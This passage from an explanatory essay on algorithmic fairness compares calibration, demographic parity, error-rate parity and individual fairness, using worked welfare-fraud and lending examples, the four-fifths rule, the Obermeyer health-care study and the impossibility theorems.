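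Other critics deny that fairness always requires calibration. Eva describes a tool that scores drivers' risk from their credit records. Among drivers with a score of 5%, the true risk is 3.75% for the young and 2.5% for the old, so the score overstates old drivers' risk by more. Among those with a score of 10%, the error favours old drivers by enough to balance this. Eva concludes that the tool does not systematically favour either age group and is fair. Hu replies that this balance does little to help an old driver with good credit, whom the tool treats as no safer than a young driver with a higher risk. Eva's example is convincing only to those who care about the total effect on each group.

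Lippert-Rasmussen (2024), in *Algorithmic and Non-Algorithmic Fairness*, says that people do not regard a lack of calibration in ordinary hiring as unfair bias, and he sees no reason to hold algorithms to a different standard. But employers rarely state a candidate's chance of success as a number, so it is hard to notice that their judgements are miscalibrated. People who did notice might decide that hiring was unfair too.

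In *Is calibration a fairness requirement?*, Loi and Heitz (2022) take a more moderate position. They equate fairness with the absence of discrimination and argue that a failure of calibration is unfair in some cases but not in others, so no single example can show whether it is unfair in all the others.

### A calibrated way to discriminate

Calibration does not require a lender to use all the information it has. Suppose 1,000 people from a minority group, all living in the same postcode, apply for loans. Half have an 80% chance of repaying and half have a 20% chance. Their credit histories would show which are which, but the lender looks only at the postcode and gives everyone a score of 50%. The score is calibrated, because half of the applicants from that postcode repay. But the lender requires a score of at least 60%, so it refuses all 1,000 applicants, including the 500 with an 80%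 chance of repaying.

Another 1,000 applicants, from the majority group, live in a different postcode. Of these, 800 have an 80% chance of repaying and 200 have a 30% chance, so the lender can expect 700 to repay. They all get a score of 70%, which is also calibrated, and they all get loans. The lender has applied one threshold to calibrated scores, yet it has lent to 200 people with a 30% chance of repaying and refused 500 with an 80% chance. It has also lost business, because with credit histories and the same threshold it would have made 1,300 loans with an expected repayment rate of 80%, instead of 1,000 with a rate of 70%.

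Corbett-Davies and Goel use an example like this to link calibration to redlining, an illegal practice in which American banks judged applicants by their neighbourhood to avoid lending to minorities. A developer who leaves out useful information through inexperience can cause the same harm.

Error rates would reveal a problem, because the lender refuses every minority applicant who would have repaid and none of the majority applicants who would have. But a lender who used credit histories properly would still refuse 20% of the minority applicants who would have repaid and 9% of the majority ones, so a gap alone does not identify the dishonest lender. Checking calibration in smaller groups works better here, because it shows that minority applicants with good credit histories score 50% but repay 80% of the time. The auditor needs the credit histories to check this. *Algorithmic decision making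 and the cost of fairness* concludes that scores and outcomes alone cannot show whether someone has designed a score to discriminate, so auditors must also inspect the algorithm. The paper found no evidence that organisations had deliberately ignored relevant information in this way.

### When to ask for calibration

The redlining example shows that calibration is not sufficient for fairness. Calibration is also not evidence that a developer tried to be fair. *The Implicit Fairness Criterion of Unconstrained Learning*, by Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt, proves that in many settings ordinary training with no fairness requirement produces scores that are close to calibrated for each group. It also proves that the closer a score comes to the best possible prediction, the more strongly it violates equal error rates and demographic parity.

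As Loi and Heitz argue, calibration is also not necessary for every fair decision. The case for it is strongest when a tool presents its score as a probability and people act on that number without correcting it. If the number is too high for one group, members of that group will bear burdens that equally risky people in other groups escape. This makes calibration a good minimum standard for scores used for several decisions with different thresholds, such as medical risk scores, where a doctor might order a test at 5% and operate at 40%.

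Even then, the guarantee covers only the recorded outcome, so a score that is perfectly calibrated for arrests can still be wrong about crime.

Predictive parity is more useful when staff see only a flag, not a score, and need to know how seriously to take it. DWP made this kind of check when it compared refusal rates by nationality. The check takes little extra work because it needs outcomes only for flagged cases, which staff investigate anyway. To test calibration across all scores, DWP would also need outcomes for people with low scores, which it can get from its random sample of low-risk requests.

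## The view that groups should be selected at equal rates

Equal error rates and calibration both judge a system against the recorded outcome. Demographic parity ignores that outcome and requires only that the system select the same share of each group. In the fraud example:

P(flag | A) = P(flag | B)

The strongest argument for this definition is that past discrimination may have shaped the records. A system that agrees with such records may be repeating the discrimination, so its agreement does not prove that it is fair.

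The invented welfare office recorded 500 frauds in group A and 200 in group B. Suppose that 350 people in each group had committed fraud, but inspectors wrongly recorded 150 honest people in group A as fraudsters and missed 150 fraudsters in group B. A tool that matched the records perfectly would appear to make no mistakes, so it would satisfy equal error rates, predictive parity and calibration. But it would send 150 honest people in group A to investigators and miss 150 fraudsters in group B. A check for demographic parity would reveal a problem, because the tool flags 50% of group A and 20% of group B.

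### The four-fifths rule

The best-known test of this kind, the four-fifths rule, comes from American employment law. *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), by the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, recounts its history. Duke Power, an electricity company, required a high-school education or a passing score on a general intelligence test for some jobs. Both requirements excluded Black applicants disproportionately, and neither was significantly related to doing the job well. In 1971 the Supreme Court held that the Civil Rights Act forbade such requirements even if the employer did not intend to discriminate. Lawyers call this kind of discrimination disparate impact. In 1978 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and three other federal bodies included the four-fifths rule in their guidelines on hiring tests.

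The rule divides each group's selection rate by that of the most selected group to get the impact ratio. A ratio below 0.8 is a sign of disparate impact. Matt Kusner and Joshua Loftus give an example in an essay in Stoyanovich and Wood's university course reader, *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*. If an employer offers jobs to 25% of women, the highest rate of any group, it must offer them to at least 20% of men.

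"Selected" here means getting the good result, which for a welfare claimant is being cleared. The hypothetical tool clears 50% of group A and 80% of group B. Group A's impact ratio is therefore 0.5 ÷ 0.8 = 0.625, so the tool would fail.

A low ratio can arise by chance when the numbers are small, so there is also a test of statistical significance. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, give the formula they used to apply the rule to real hiring decisions. Writing s for a group's selection rate and n for its size:

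p = (s_A × n_A + s_B × n_B) ÷ (n_A + n_B)

z = |s_A − s_B| ÷ √[p(1 − p)(1/n_A + 1/n_B)]

The gap counts as significant if z is at least 1.96, which would happen about 5% of the time if chance were the only cause. For the welfare office, p is 0.65 and z is about 14. If the office had screened only ten people in each group and cleared five and eight of them, the ratio would still be 0.625, but the tool would not fail because z would be 1.4. If it had cleared 720 of 1,000 people in one group and 800 of 1,000 in the other, z would be 4.2, but the tool would pass because the ratio would be 0.9.

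The rule is less useful for rare burdens. If a tool flags 2% of one group and 1% of another for investigation, it clears 98% and 99%. The impact ratio based on those clearance rates is 0.99, even though members of the first group are twice as likely to face an investigation.

Failing the rule does not make a hiring test illegal. The employer can defend the test by showing that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity. The challenger can then try to show that the employer refused an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact. The law can therefore require an employer to justify unequal selection rates, but it does not require demographic parity.

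The Office of Legal Counsel nevertheless concluded in June 2026 that the EEOC's guidelines were unconstitutional because they push employers to make decisions based on race. The office cites the fire department of New Haven, Connecticut, which discarded the results of a promotion exam after white firefighters outperformed other candidates, because it feared a disparate-impact claim. The Supreme Court ruled in 2009 that discarding the results was itself discrimination, and found no strong evidence that the department would have lost such a claim. Fear of liability can therefore distort employers' decisions even when the law allows the test.

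In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Charlotte Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, defends disparate-impact law, arguing that it rightly judges any screening tool by whether the tool measures what the job requires. She thinks the protection is especially important when software rejects qualified people for reasons that even the employer cannot adequately explain.

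The EEOC voted 2–1 on 8 December 2026 to rescind the guidelines' selection standards, including the four-fifths rule, according to TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule*. Employers can still be held liable for disparate impact. Before the vote, National Law Review reported that the EEOC planned for the change to take effect in January 2027 and did not intend it to affect how other agencies use the guidelines.

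### Assumptions about the records

Whether unequal selection is a fault depends partly on what the records actually measure. Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016) argue in *On the (im)possibility of fairness* that each definition of fairness assumes something about what the records measure, and that its supporters often leave this assumption unstated.

Friedler and colleagues give the example of a college that wants to admit students with grit, meaning perseverance and passion for a goal. The college cannot observe grit directly, so it uses applicants' scores on a survey. The researchers call the traits the college cares about the "construct space", its measurements of them the "observed space", and its decisions the "decision space". Because nobody can see the construct space, anyone designing a fair procedure has to assume something about it.

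One possible assumption, called "what you see is what you get", is that the measurements reflect the real traits, apart from small errors. The college can then be fair by treating applicants with similar measurements similarly. Forcing equal selection rates would be unfair, because applicants who really were alike would get different decisions.

The alternative assumption, "we're all equal", is that the traits have nearly the same distribution in every group. If so, any large gap between the groups' measurements must come from how the traits are measured. Friedler and colleagues mention research suggesting that verbal questions in the SAT, an American college entrance exam, work differently for African-American students. They prove that if the groups are equal, selecting from them at equal rates avoids discrimination between them, however distorted the measurements are. Treating people with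 similar measurements alike would carry the distortion into the decisions.

At the welfare office, the groups contain 500 and 200 fraudsters under the first assumption and equal numbers under the second. The records would look the same in either case, so they cannot show which assumption is correct. Both may be wrong. If the groups differ but the records exaggerate the difference, equal selection is unfair to the group with less fraud, while selection based on the records is unfair to the group with more.

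### Testing a proxy

Other evidence can make one of these assumptions more believable. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2021) borrow tests from the social sciences for checking whether a proxy measures the concept it stands for. They argue that many harms people attribute to unfair algorithms come from a mismatch between the proxy and the concept.

One way to test a measurement is to check that it stays stable when the thing it measures has not changed. A New York teacher with 26 years' experience scored 6 out of 100 on a model of teacher effectiveness one year and 96 the next. His teaching is very unlikely to have changed that much, so the model was probably measuring something else.

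Another test compares the proxy with related facts that the model did not use. The comparison has to be independent. For example, COMPAS scores would probably agree with those of another tool that learned from arrests, but that agreement would not show that either tool measures crime.

### The health-care study

A comparison with independent facts revealed the bias in the American health-care program described earlier. The program gave selected patients help such as dedicated nurses and additional primary-care appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, a study by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues, covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients of a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The program's scoring tool used the previous year's insurance claims but not race. Patients with scores in the top 3% qualified automatically, and doctors considered others who scored above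 the 55th percentile.

The researchers compared patients with the same score. At the cut-off for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings showed that Black patients' diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia were also more severe.

As a prediction of medical spending, however, the tool was well calibrated. Black patients with the median score later cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. But among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients. All the patients had insurance, so the researchers considered other explanations, including difficulties with transport, work and child care, lower trust in the health system, and doctors' treatment of Black patients. Whatever the reason for this gap, a tool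 that predicted spending accurately would underestimate Black patients' needs.

The rise in the share of Black patients from 17.7% to 46.5%, mentioned earlier, comes from a simulation. The researchers repeatedly replaced a white patient just above the cut-off for automatic selection with a sicker Black patient just below it, until the patients on either side were equally ill.

*AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026) attributes this rise to replacing cost with a closer measure of need, but that change had a smaller effect. When the researchers trained their own models, Black patients made up 14.1% of the top-scoring group if the model predicted total cost and 26.7% if it predicted active chronic conditions. The simulation could use patients' actual illnesses, whereas a real tool has to predict them. The paper is still right that the original tool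 was "competently predicting the wrong thing", and that an audit has to question which outcome a tool predicts.

Doctors corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who eventually joined the program, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random from those with similar scores. Changing the tool reduced the bias more. Its manufacturer confirmed the bias in data on more than 3.5 million patients and worked with the researchers on a version that predicted a combination of cost and health. Chicago Booth, the business school of one of the researchers, reported that this reduced the bias by 86% on one measure, while Public Health Post's *Race and Algorithms* puts the reduction at 84%.

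The study is strong evidence against trusting a recorded outcome just because a system predicts it well, but it does not support equal selection as the remedy. Black patients made up 11.9% of the sample and 17.7% of those automatically selected, so the tool was already selecting them about 1.6 times as often as white patients. White patients' impact ratio was 0.63, so an auditor who relied on the four-fifths rule would have suspected bias against them. Equalising the rates would have taken places from Black patients who needed them. The "we're all equal" assumption was wrong here because the groups were not equally ill. A calibration check using illness instead of cost exposed the bias.

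### If the records are right

Demographic parity can force a system to make mistakes. Suppose the welfare office keeps its total of 700 investigations but flags 350 people in each group. If the records are right, only 200 people in group B committed fraud, so at least 150 of the 350 people flagged there are innocent. In group A, at least 150 of the 500 fraudsters are not flagged. Even a tool that could identify every fraudster would have to make these mistakes to satisfy demographic parity, but it could satisfy equal error rates without making any.

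Kusner and Loftus report a similar criticism about arrests for violent crime. Men commit more violence than women, so equal arrest rates would require police to arrest innocent women or leave violent men alone.

Defenders can reply that the objection assumes the records are accurate. The 150 people in group B are innocent only if inspectors overlooked no fraud there, and the 150 in group A are guilty only if inspectors recorded no honest people as fraudsters. Assuming 700 fraudsters in total, the table gives the smallest possible number of mistakes (innocent people flagged plus fraudsters missed) for different true levels of fraud.

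| True number of fraudsters (A, B) | Fewest mistakes if the office follows the records (flags 500, 200) | Fewest mistakes under demographic parity (flags 350, 350) |
|---|---|---|
| 500, 200 | 0 | 300 |
| 425, 275 | 150 | 150 |
| 400, 300 | 200 | 100 |
| 350, 350 | 300 | 0 |

Parity makes fewer mistakes than the other policy only when faulty records account for more than half of the recorded gap. The reply therefore works only where there is good reason to think the records are badly distorted. Even then, an office that can recheck a random sample of old cases may do better to correct the records than to assume the groups are equal.

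Another reply is that equal rates can be justified even if the records are accurate. Friedler and colleagues point out that "we're all equal" can also be a decision to treat groups as equal because their differences come from circumstances outside people's control. They draw on the economist John Roemer, who argues that people should be held responsible for their own effort and choices but not for the circumstances of their birth. A college might admit students from different social classes at similar rates to make up for unequal schooling.

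This argument is reasonable for college places but much weaker for fraud investigations. Poverty might explain why group A commits more fraud, but that does not justify investigating innocent people in group B to make the rates equal.

### Sharing out opportunities

Demographic parity works best for distributing opportunities, such as college places, training and job interviews, when an institution wants to widen access or has good evidence that its records understate one group's abilities. It is also practical when there is no reliable record of outcomes. An employer never learns how well rejected applicants would have done the job, but it can still compare selection rates. Demographic parity is poorly suited to medical care when one group is sicker, and to punishments when the records of guilt are reliable.

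Even where parity is appropriate, it does not ensure that the system chooses well within each group. The welfare office could meet its target in group B by picking 350 people at random. If the records are right, this would flag 280 honest people and 70 fraudsters on average. Friedler and colleagues discuss an employer who deliberately invites underqualified minority candidates to interview. The interview rates look equal, but the employer then hires only white applicants. They propose measuring final hiring decisions instead of interviews. That would catch this employer, but not one who hired equal shares of each group while choosing carefully in one and carelessly in the other.

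## Why the group definitions cannot all hold at once

If groups have different base rates and a welfare office's tool makes mistakes, the tool cannot be useful and also satisfy all three of equal error rates, calibration and demographic parity. Researchers who studied educational and employment tests found conflicts of this kind in the 1960s and 1970s, as Smola and Smola (2026) recount in *The Pokémon Theorem*. The COMPAS dispute led others to prove the modern versions, and the proofs need only school algebra.

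### The arithmetic of flags

Take a group of N people with base rate p, so that it contains p × N fraudsters and (1 − p) × N honest people. Write FPR and FNR for the false positive and false negative rates, and PPV (positive predictive value) for the share of flags that are correct. Then:

correct flags = (1 − FNR) × p × N

wrong flags = FPR × (1 − p) × N

wrong flags ÷ correct flags = (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV

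Putting the first two lines into the third cancels N, and rearranging gives:

FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR)

*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) used this identity to explain the COMPAS results. The identity is based only on counts of people, so it holds however the tool works.

In the fraud example, the identity gives 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 20% for group A and 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 5% for group B, as in the original tables. The last two factors are the same in both groups, so the fourfold gap comes entirely from the first, the number of fraudsters per honest person.

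If the office uses the lottery from the earlier example to give group B error rates of 20% as well, only 160 of the 320 flags in that group are correct. A flag is then right 50% of the time in group B and 80% of the time in group A, so predictive parity no longer holds even though the error rates are equal.

If the base rates are equal, the first factor is the same for both groups and the conflict disappears. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives a perfect classifier as the only other exception, but the tool just has to avoid flagging honest people, which few real tools come close to doing. If every flag is correct and the tool misses 20% of fraudsters in each group, it has both equal error rates and predictive parity.

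The identity also shows how much of the COMPAS gap was unavoidable. In ProPublica's counts, the false positive rate for Black defendants was 1.91 times the rate for white defendants. This ratio is the product of three factors: 1.63 from the difference in base rates, 0.85 because flags were slightly more often correct for Black defendants, and 1.38 because the tool flagged a larger share of Black reoffenders than of white reoffenders. With exact predictive parity and equal false negative rates, the ratio would still have been 1.63.

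A more accurate tool would leave that ratio in place but make the gap much smaller. If flags were right 90% of the time and the tool caught 80% of reoffenders of each race, the false positive rates would be 9.4% and 5.8%, a gap of under four percentage points, compared with 21 in ProPublica's data. The mathematics therefore explains why there was a gap but does not justify its size.

Chouldechova considers a simple policy that gives the longest permitted sentence to everyone flagged as high-risk and the shortest to everyone else. If those two sentences differ by a year, then under the false positive rates ProPublica reported, Black defendants who did not reoffend would serve about two and a half months longer, on average, than white defendants who did not reoffend.

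### The arithmetic of scores

*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a separate result for scores. The first of its three conditions is calibration within groups. The other two extend the idea of equal error rates to scores. The average score of honest people must be the same in every group, and so must the average score of fraudsters.

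If ten people have a calibrated score of 70%, seven of them are fraudsters and their scores add up to seven. In the same way, the scores of a whole group add up to its number of fraudsters. Let x be the average score of honest people and y the average score of fraudsters. The last two conditions require x and y to be the same in both groups, so in the fraud example:

Group A: 500x + 500y = 500

Group B: 800x + 200y = 200

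The two equations simplify to x + y = 1 and 4x + y = 1. Subtracting the first from the second gives 3x = 0, so x = 0 and y = 1. Every honest person must therefore score 0% and every fraudster 100%, which is perfect prediction.

The calibrated scores used earlier (80% or 20% in group A, 80% or 5% in group B) give other points on the lines. Honest people have average scores of 32% in group A and 8.75% in group B, while fraudsters average 68% and 65%, respectively.

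If the base rates are equal, the two equations are identical, and many values of x and y satisfy them. The office could give everyone the base rate as a score. This would meet all three conditions but would not help the office choose whom to investigate. Better scores may also meet the conditions, but equal base rates do not guarantee it. The two rooms in Hedden's coin example had the same base rate and calibrated scores, but their averages differed.

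The proof applies to scores from any source, including tools that use group membership, tools that do not, and a caseworker's own estimates.

Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that scores can come close to meeting all three conditions only if prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. If the office tolerates a gap of five percentage points in each average, the two equations limit the average score of honest people in group A to 8.3%. The present tool gives them an average of 32%, so it would have to be far better. If group B's base rate were 40% instead of 20%, the limit would be 25%. If it were 45%, the office could give everyone their group's base rate as a score and stay within the tolerance.

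### Adding demographic parity

Demographic parity conflicts with both other definitions. By McNamara's result, if error rates are equal across groups, the gap in selection rates is the gap in base rates multiplied by the difference between the true and false positive rates. When base rates differ, selection rates can match only if the true and false positive rates are equal, which means the tool flags honest people at the same rate as fraudsters.

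Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, illustrate this with an invented bank that preselects mortgage applications. In its test data, 10% of younger applicants and 33% of older ones repaid on time. The bank preselects 30% of each group, and 30% of both those who repaid and those who did not. Both definitions hold, but the bank's choices are no better than random selection. The researchers, who work for the Dutch justice ministry, recommend checking base rates before relying on demographic parity, which many legal frameworks use.

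Calibration makes each group's average score equal its base rate, so two groups with different base rates cannot have the same distribution of scores. A yes-or-no flag can still satisfy both demographic parity and predictive parity, but the office will then miss more fraudsters in the group with more fraud.

Smola and Smola also show how much unfairness a useful tool has to allow. The gap in selection rates plus the larger of the two gaps in error rates must be at least as large as the product in McNamara's result. The adjusted tool with equal error rates is at this limit, with a gap of 18 percentage points in selection rates.

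Their main theorem, which is broader, is that a tool can pass any finite list of tests comparing the groups' data and still fail another, unless the data are identical in both groups. This holds even when base rates are equal. But under the theorem, every difference between the groups' data counts as potential unfairness, including differences that nobody would object to. On the COMPAS data, the remaining difference was too small to measure once a tool had passed the two best tests. Those tests were directions computed from the data rather than any of the familiar definitions. Although the theorem is a good reason to distrust a certificate of fairness, it is only weak evidence that any particular tool is unfair.

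### Looking for a way around the conflict

One way to soften the conflict is to keep calibration but require only one kind of error, measured by average scores, to be equal across groups. *On Fairness and Calibration* (Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues, 2017) does this by replacing the scores of randomly chosen members of the better-predicted group with that group's base rate, which makes the group's scores less accurate.

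In the fraud example, fraudsters average 68% in group A and 65% in group B. If the office replaces a random sixth of group A's scores with 50%, its fraudsters also average 65%. The scores remain calibrated, because half of the people picked at random are fraudsters. But the average score of honest people in group A rises from 32% to 35%, further from group B's 8.75%. The same method cannot equalise the honest people's averages, because even if the office gave everyone in group B the base rate of 20%, honest people there would average 20%, compared with 32% in group A.

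Pleiss and colleagues found the same problems in real data. When they predicted whether people earned over $50,000, equalising false negatives between women and men widened the gap in false positives. In a heart-disease dataset of 906 adults, they compared middle-aged people with seniors and counted a missed case as three times as bad as a false alarm. The two groups' weighted error rates were already similar, so little had to change. On COMPAS, they could not equalise false positives without giving up calibration. They also proved that equalising two kinds of error while keeping calibration requires perfect prediction, and that no calibrated method can make fewer errors than theirs unless the original scores improve. They doubted that people would accept a medical or criminal-justice tool that withheld information at random, as their method does, and suggested that it may be better to choose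 one goal.

Reich and Vijaykumar (2020) show in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* that the two definitions can both hold in more cases if the scores must be calibrated but only the decisions that follow from one cut-off must have equal error rates.

The adjusted fraud tool can give calibrated scores and still produce equal error rates at some cut-offs. In group A, it gives flagged people a score of 80% and everyone else 20%. In group B, it gives flagged people 50% and everyone else 5.9%, since 40 of the 680 unflagged people are fraudsters. All four scores are calibrated. A caseworker who investigates everyone with a score of at least 40% will have error rates of 20% in both groups. But flagged people are still less likely to be fraudsters in group B, and the equal error rates depend on the cut-off. A caseworker who used 60% would investigate nobody in group B.

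The method works only if, in each group, the outcome rate is at least the cut-off among people who are flagged and below the cut-off among those who are not. More informative data make this condition easier to meet. Reich and Vijaykumar applied the method to the Broward County scores with a cut-off of 54%, and it removed the racial gaps in error rates while keeping the scores calibrated. This result does not contradict that of Pleiss and colleagues, who compared average scores instead of decisions at a single cut-off.

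They also tested a lending version on an American household survey, predicting whether people could pay their rent, mortgage and bills two years later. They equalised only the share of reliable payers who got loans:

| | Reliable payers approved, more educated | Reliable payers approved, less educated | Lender's loss (index) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate model | 79.5% | 66.1% | 0.517 |
| Calibrated, with equal approval of reliable payers | 72.7% | 72.7% | 0.532 |
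| Most accurate model without sensitive data | 60.3% | 51.8% | 0.591 |

Equality cost the lender about 3%, and some reliable payers with more education lost their loans. Leaving out sensitive data, a common attempt at fairness, was worse for the lender and for reliable payers in both groups.

In *The Possibility of Fairness* (2023), the most optimistic study, Bell, Bynum and colleagues argue that few practitioners need exact equality. They searched a grid of whole percentages for combinations of false positive rate, false negative rate and PPV that would satisfy the identity in both groups. Across all pairs of base rates, the number of solutions rose from 3,640 with no tolerance to 199,314 with a tolerance of 10 percentage points. With a tolerance of 5 points, there were many solutions when base rates differed by up to 10 points, and sometimes up to 20.

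But a tolerance in percentage points can hide a large relative gap. Imagine a better fraud tool that catches 375 fraudsters and flags 42 honest people in group A, and catches 160 and flags 28 in group B. Each of the three measures differs by no more than five points between the groups, but the false positive rates are 8.4% and 3.5%, so an honest person in group A is still 2.4 times as likely to face an investigation as one in group B.

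For their experiments on real data, Bell and colleagues therefore used ratios, requiring each group's measures to be between 0.8 and 1.2 times those of a reference group. They tested 32 combinations of a prediction task and a characteristic such as sex or race, drawn from five datasets. In 29, they found at least one selection of people that met all three requirements without losing accuracy. The three failures included a German test in Ukraine, with base rates of 27% for rural students and 9% for urban ones. In a diabetes dataset with base rates of 90% for women and 45% for men, a solution existed only if the tool selected no more than about 10% of people.

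These results are weaker than they sound because the search program knew everyone's true outcome when it chose whom to select, whereas a real tool has to predict it. Bell and colleagues showed that suitable selections exist, but not how to train a model to find them. Their work is still a good reason to calculate the size of the conflict before giving up on a definition, especially when base rates are close.

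Other researchers have tried to change the base rates. Developers can resample their training data until the recorded outcomes are equally common in each group, but this does not change the people the tool will judge. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) describes a hiring study in which resampling seemed to achieve parity on the usual measures, but a check against audit-study data still found a disparity of about 10%.

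Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, consider changing people's behaviour instead. In their mathematical model, people decide whether to comply with a rule partly based on what will happen if the tool flags them. The institution first equalises error rates by making some decisions at random. It then adjusts penalties or rewards until both groups comply equally often, which makes predictive parity hold too. For example, the welfare office might raise the penalty for fraud in group A until that group's fraud rate fell to 20%. This removes the conflict, but two people who receive the same decision may face different consequences because of their group. Institutions already scale some fines to income, as Penn and Patty point out, but scaling them to race or nationality would be much harder to defend.

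### What is left to choose

The mathematics limits the options but does not determine which one the office should pick. The office could produce any of the results below by randomly cancelling some of the original tool's flags or adding new ones.

| | Honest people flagged (A, B) | Fraudsters missed (A, B) | Flags that are correct (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original tool: predictive parity and equal false negative rates | 100, 40 | 100, 40 | 80%, 80% |
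| Equal error rates | 100, 160 | 100, 40 | 80%, 50% |
| Predictive parity and equal false positive rates | 25, 40 | 400, 40 | 80%, 80% |
| Predictive parity and demographic parity | 40, 40 | 340, 40 | 80%, 80% |

Choosing a row means deciding how many missed frauds are as bad as one needless investigation, and whether it matters which group bears the mistakes. The answer may depend on how the system is used. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* suggests, for example, that equal false negative rates may matter most for a screening test that leads to a second look. That suggestion is sensible, but it rests on views about harm and responsibility that people can reject without making a mathematical error.

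The theorems limit what an accusation of bias can prove. Kleinberg and colleagues note that almost any set of risk scores can reasonably be called biased under one of their conditions. A critic who finds that one measure is unequal across groups has therefore not yet shown that a better tool was possible. A company also cannot answer the critic just by reporting one measure that is equal. Both need to explain why their measure matters for the decision at hand and what would be lost by using the alternatives.

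The theorems also take the recorded base rates as given. If inspectors' mistakes had created the whole difference in those rates between the groups, the definitions would not have to conflict when applied to actual fraud, although they would still conflict when applied to recorded fraud.

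## The view that similar people should be treated alike

The group definitions all judge a system by shares and averages, which can be equal across groups even when the system treats particular people arbitrarily. Carey and Wu (2022), in *The Fairness Field Guide*, point out that such statistics protect only the "average" member of a group. Individual fairness instead requires a system to treat any two people alike if they are alike in the ways that matter for the decision.

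In *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011), Dwork, Hardt and colleagues expressed this idea mathematically and argued that a system could satisfy demographic parity and still be "blatantly unfair" to individuals. Suppose the most talented members of the majority go into finance, while the most talented members of a minority go into science and engineering. An employer who recruits equal shares of both groups from finance will miss the best minority candidates. An advertiser can also satisfy demographic parity in bad faith by showing an advert to equal shares of both groups but choosing minority members who are likely to respond and majority members who are not.

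### Distance and treatment

Dwork and colleagues start with a measure of distance, d(x, y), which says how different two people are for the purpose of a given decision. It runs from 0 for people who are alike to 1 for people who have nothing relevant in common. For a yes-or-no decision, the condition is:

|P(selected | x) − P(selected | y)| ≤ d(x, y)

In words, two people's chances of selection may not differ by more than the distance between them.

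Suppose a bank scores applicants from 0 to 1 by their chance of repaying, and lends to everyone who scores at least 0.60. A regulator sets the distance between two applicants at five times the gap between their scores, up to a maximum of 1. Applicants who score 0.59 and 0.61 are 0.1 apart, so their chances of a loan are allowed to differ by at most 10 percentage points, but under the bank's rule they differ by 100.

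Moving the threshold does not help, because some applicants will always fall just above and just below it. *What's Individual about Individual Fairness?* (Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues, 2025) notes that if people's characteristics vary continuously, a rule without randomness can meet the condition only by giving everyone the same answer. To avoid that, the bank has to decide some loans at random. If the chance of a loan rises steadily from 0% at a score of 0.50 to 100% at 0.70, the two applicants have chances of 45% and 55%, a difference just within the limit.

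The drawback of the lottery is that the bank will refuse a quarter of the applicants who score 0.65 and lend to a quarter of those who score 0.55. *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?*, by the philosopher Fleisher (2021), reports an objection by Johnson and Jordan that a strict version of the principle would even forbid a minimum driving age. People may reasonably prefer a sharp cutoff that they know in advance.

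A remedy for differences between groups can break the condition more badly. Suppose the bank evens out its selection rates by using a threshold of 0.60 for group A and 0.50 for group B. It now rejects an applicant from group A who scores 0.55 and accepts one from group B with the same score, although the distance between them is zero. A lottery would satisfy the condition only if it gave both applicants the same chance, and the separate thresholds would then have no effect.

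A bank could always meet the condition by giving everyone the same chance of a loan. Dwork and colleagues instead let the bank choose the rule that costs it least among those that meet the condition. A computer can find this rule using a standard method called linear programming. The regulator controls the measure of distance, and the bank can pursue its own interests within that limit.

### When equal selection follows

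Dwork and colleagues also worked out the largest gap in selection rates between two groups that their condition allows. It equals the smallest average distance that people in one group would have to move along the scale for the group's scores to be distributed like the other's. Mathematicians call this the earthmover distance, because moving the scores is like reshaping a pile of earth.

In the bank's case, suppose half of group A scores 0.65 and half scores 0.55, while half of group B scores 0.55 and half scores 0.45. Lowering every score in group A by 0.10 makes the two groups' scores match. Under the regulator's measure, this moves people an average distance of 0.5, the smallest that would make the groups match, so the selection rates can differ by up to 50 percentage points. The bank reaches that limit if the chance of a loan rises steadily from 0% at a score of 0.45 to 100% at 0.65,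 because it then lends to 75% of group A and 25% of group B. If the two groups' scores had been distributed identically, the distance would have been zero and demographic parity would have followed.

When the groups differ greatly, treating similar people alike may not prevent deliberate discrimination. In an example from the paper, a minority makes up 10% of the population, and a segment with poor credit contains 90% of the minority and 10% of the majority. A lender that wants no minority customers can send the whole segment a hostile advert. Everyone in the segment is treated the same, but the advert drives away nine in ten minority customers and only one in ten from the majority.

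For such cases, Dwork and colleagues propose "fair affirmative action", which requires demographic parity. It relaxes the condition between groups but keeps it within each group. The method matches each minority member with the most similar majority members possible, and gives the minority member the average of those majority members' chances. The lender cannot reach parity by choosing minority customers carelessly, because similar minority customers must still have similar chances.

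### Who decides who is similar?

This approach depends on how the distance between people is measured. Dwork and colleagues admit that justifying the measure is one of the most challenging parts of their proposal. Ideally it would reflect the truth about who is similar, but they expect it to be society's best approximation. They want the measure to be public and open to revision, and suggest that a regulator might impose it or a civil rights organisation might propose it. Credit scores and the formulas that some colleges use to combine grades and test scores already serve a similar purpose.

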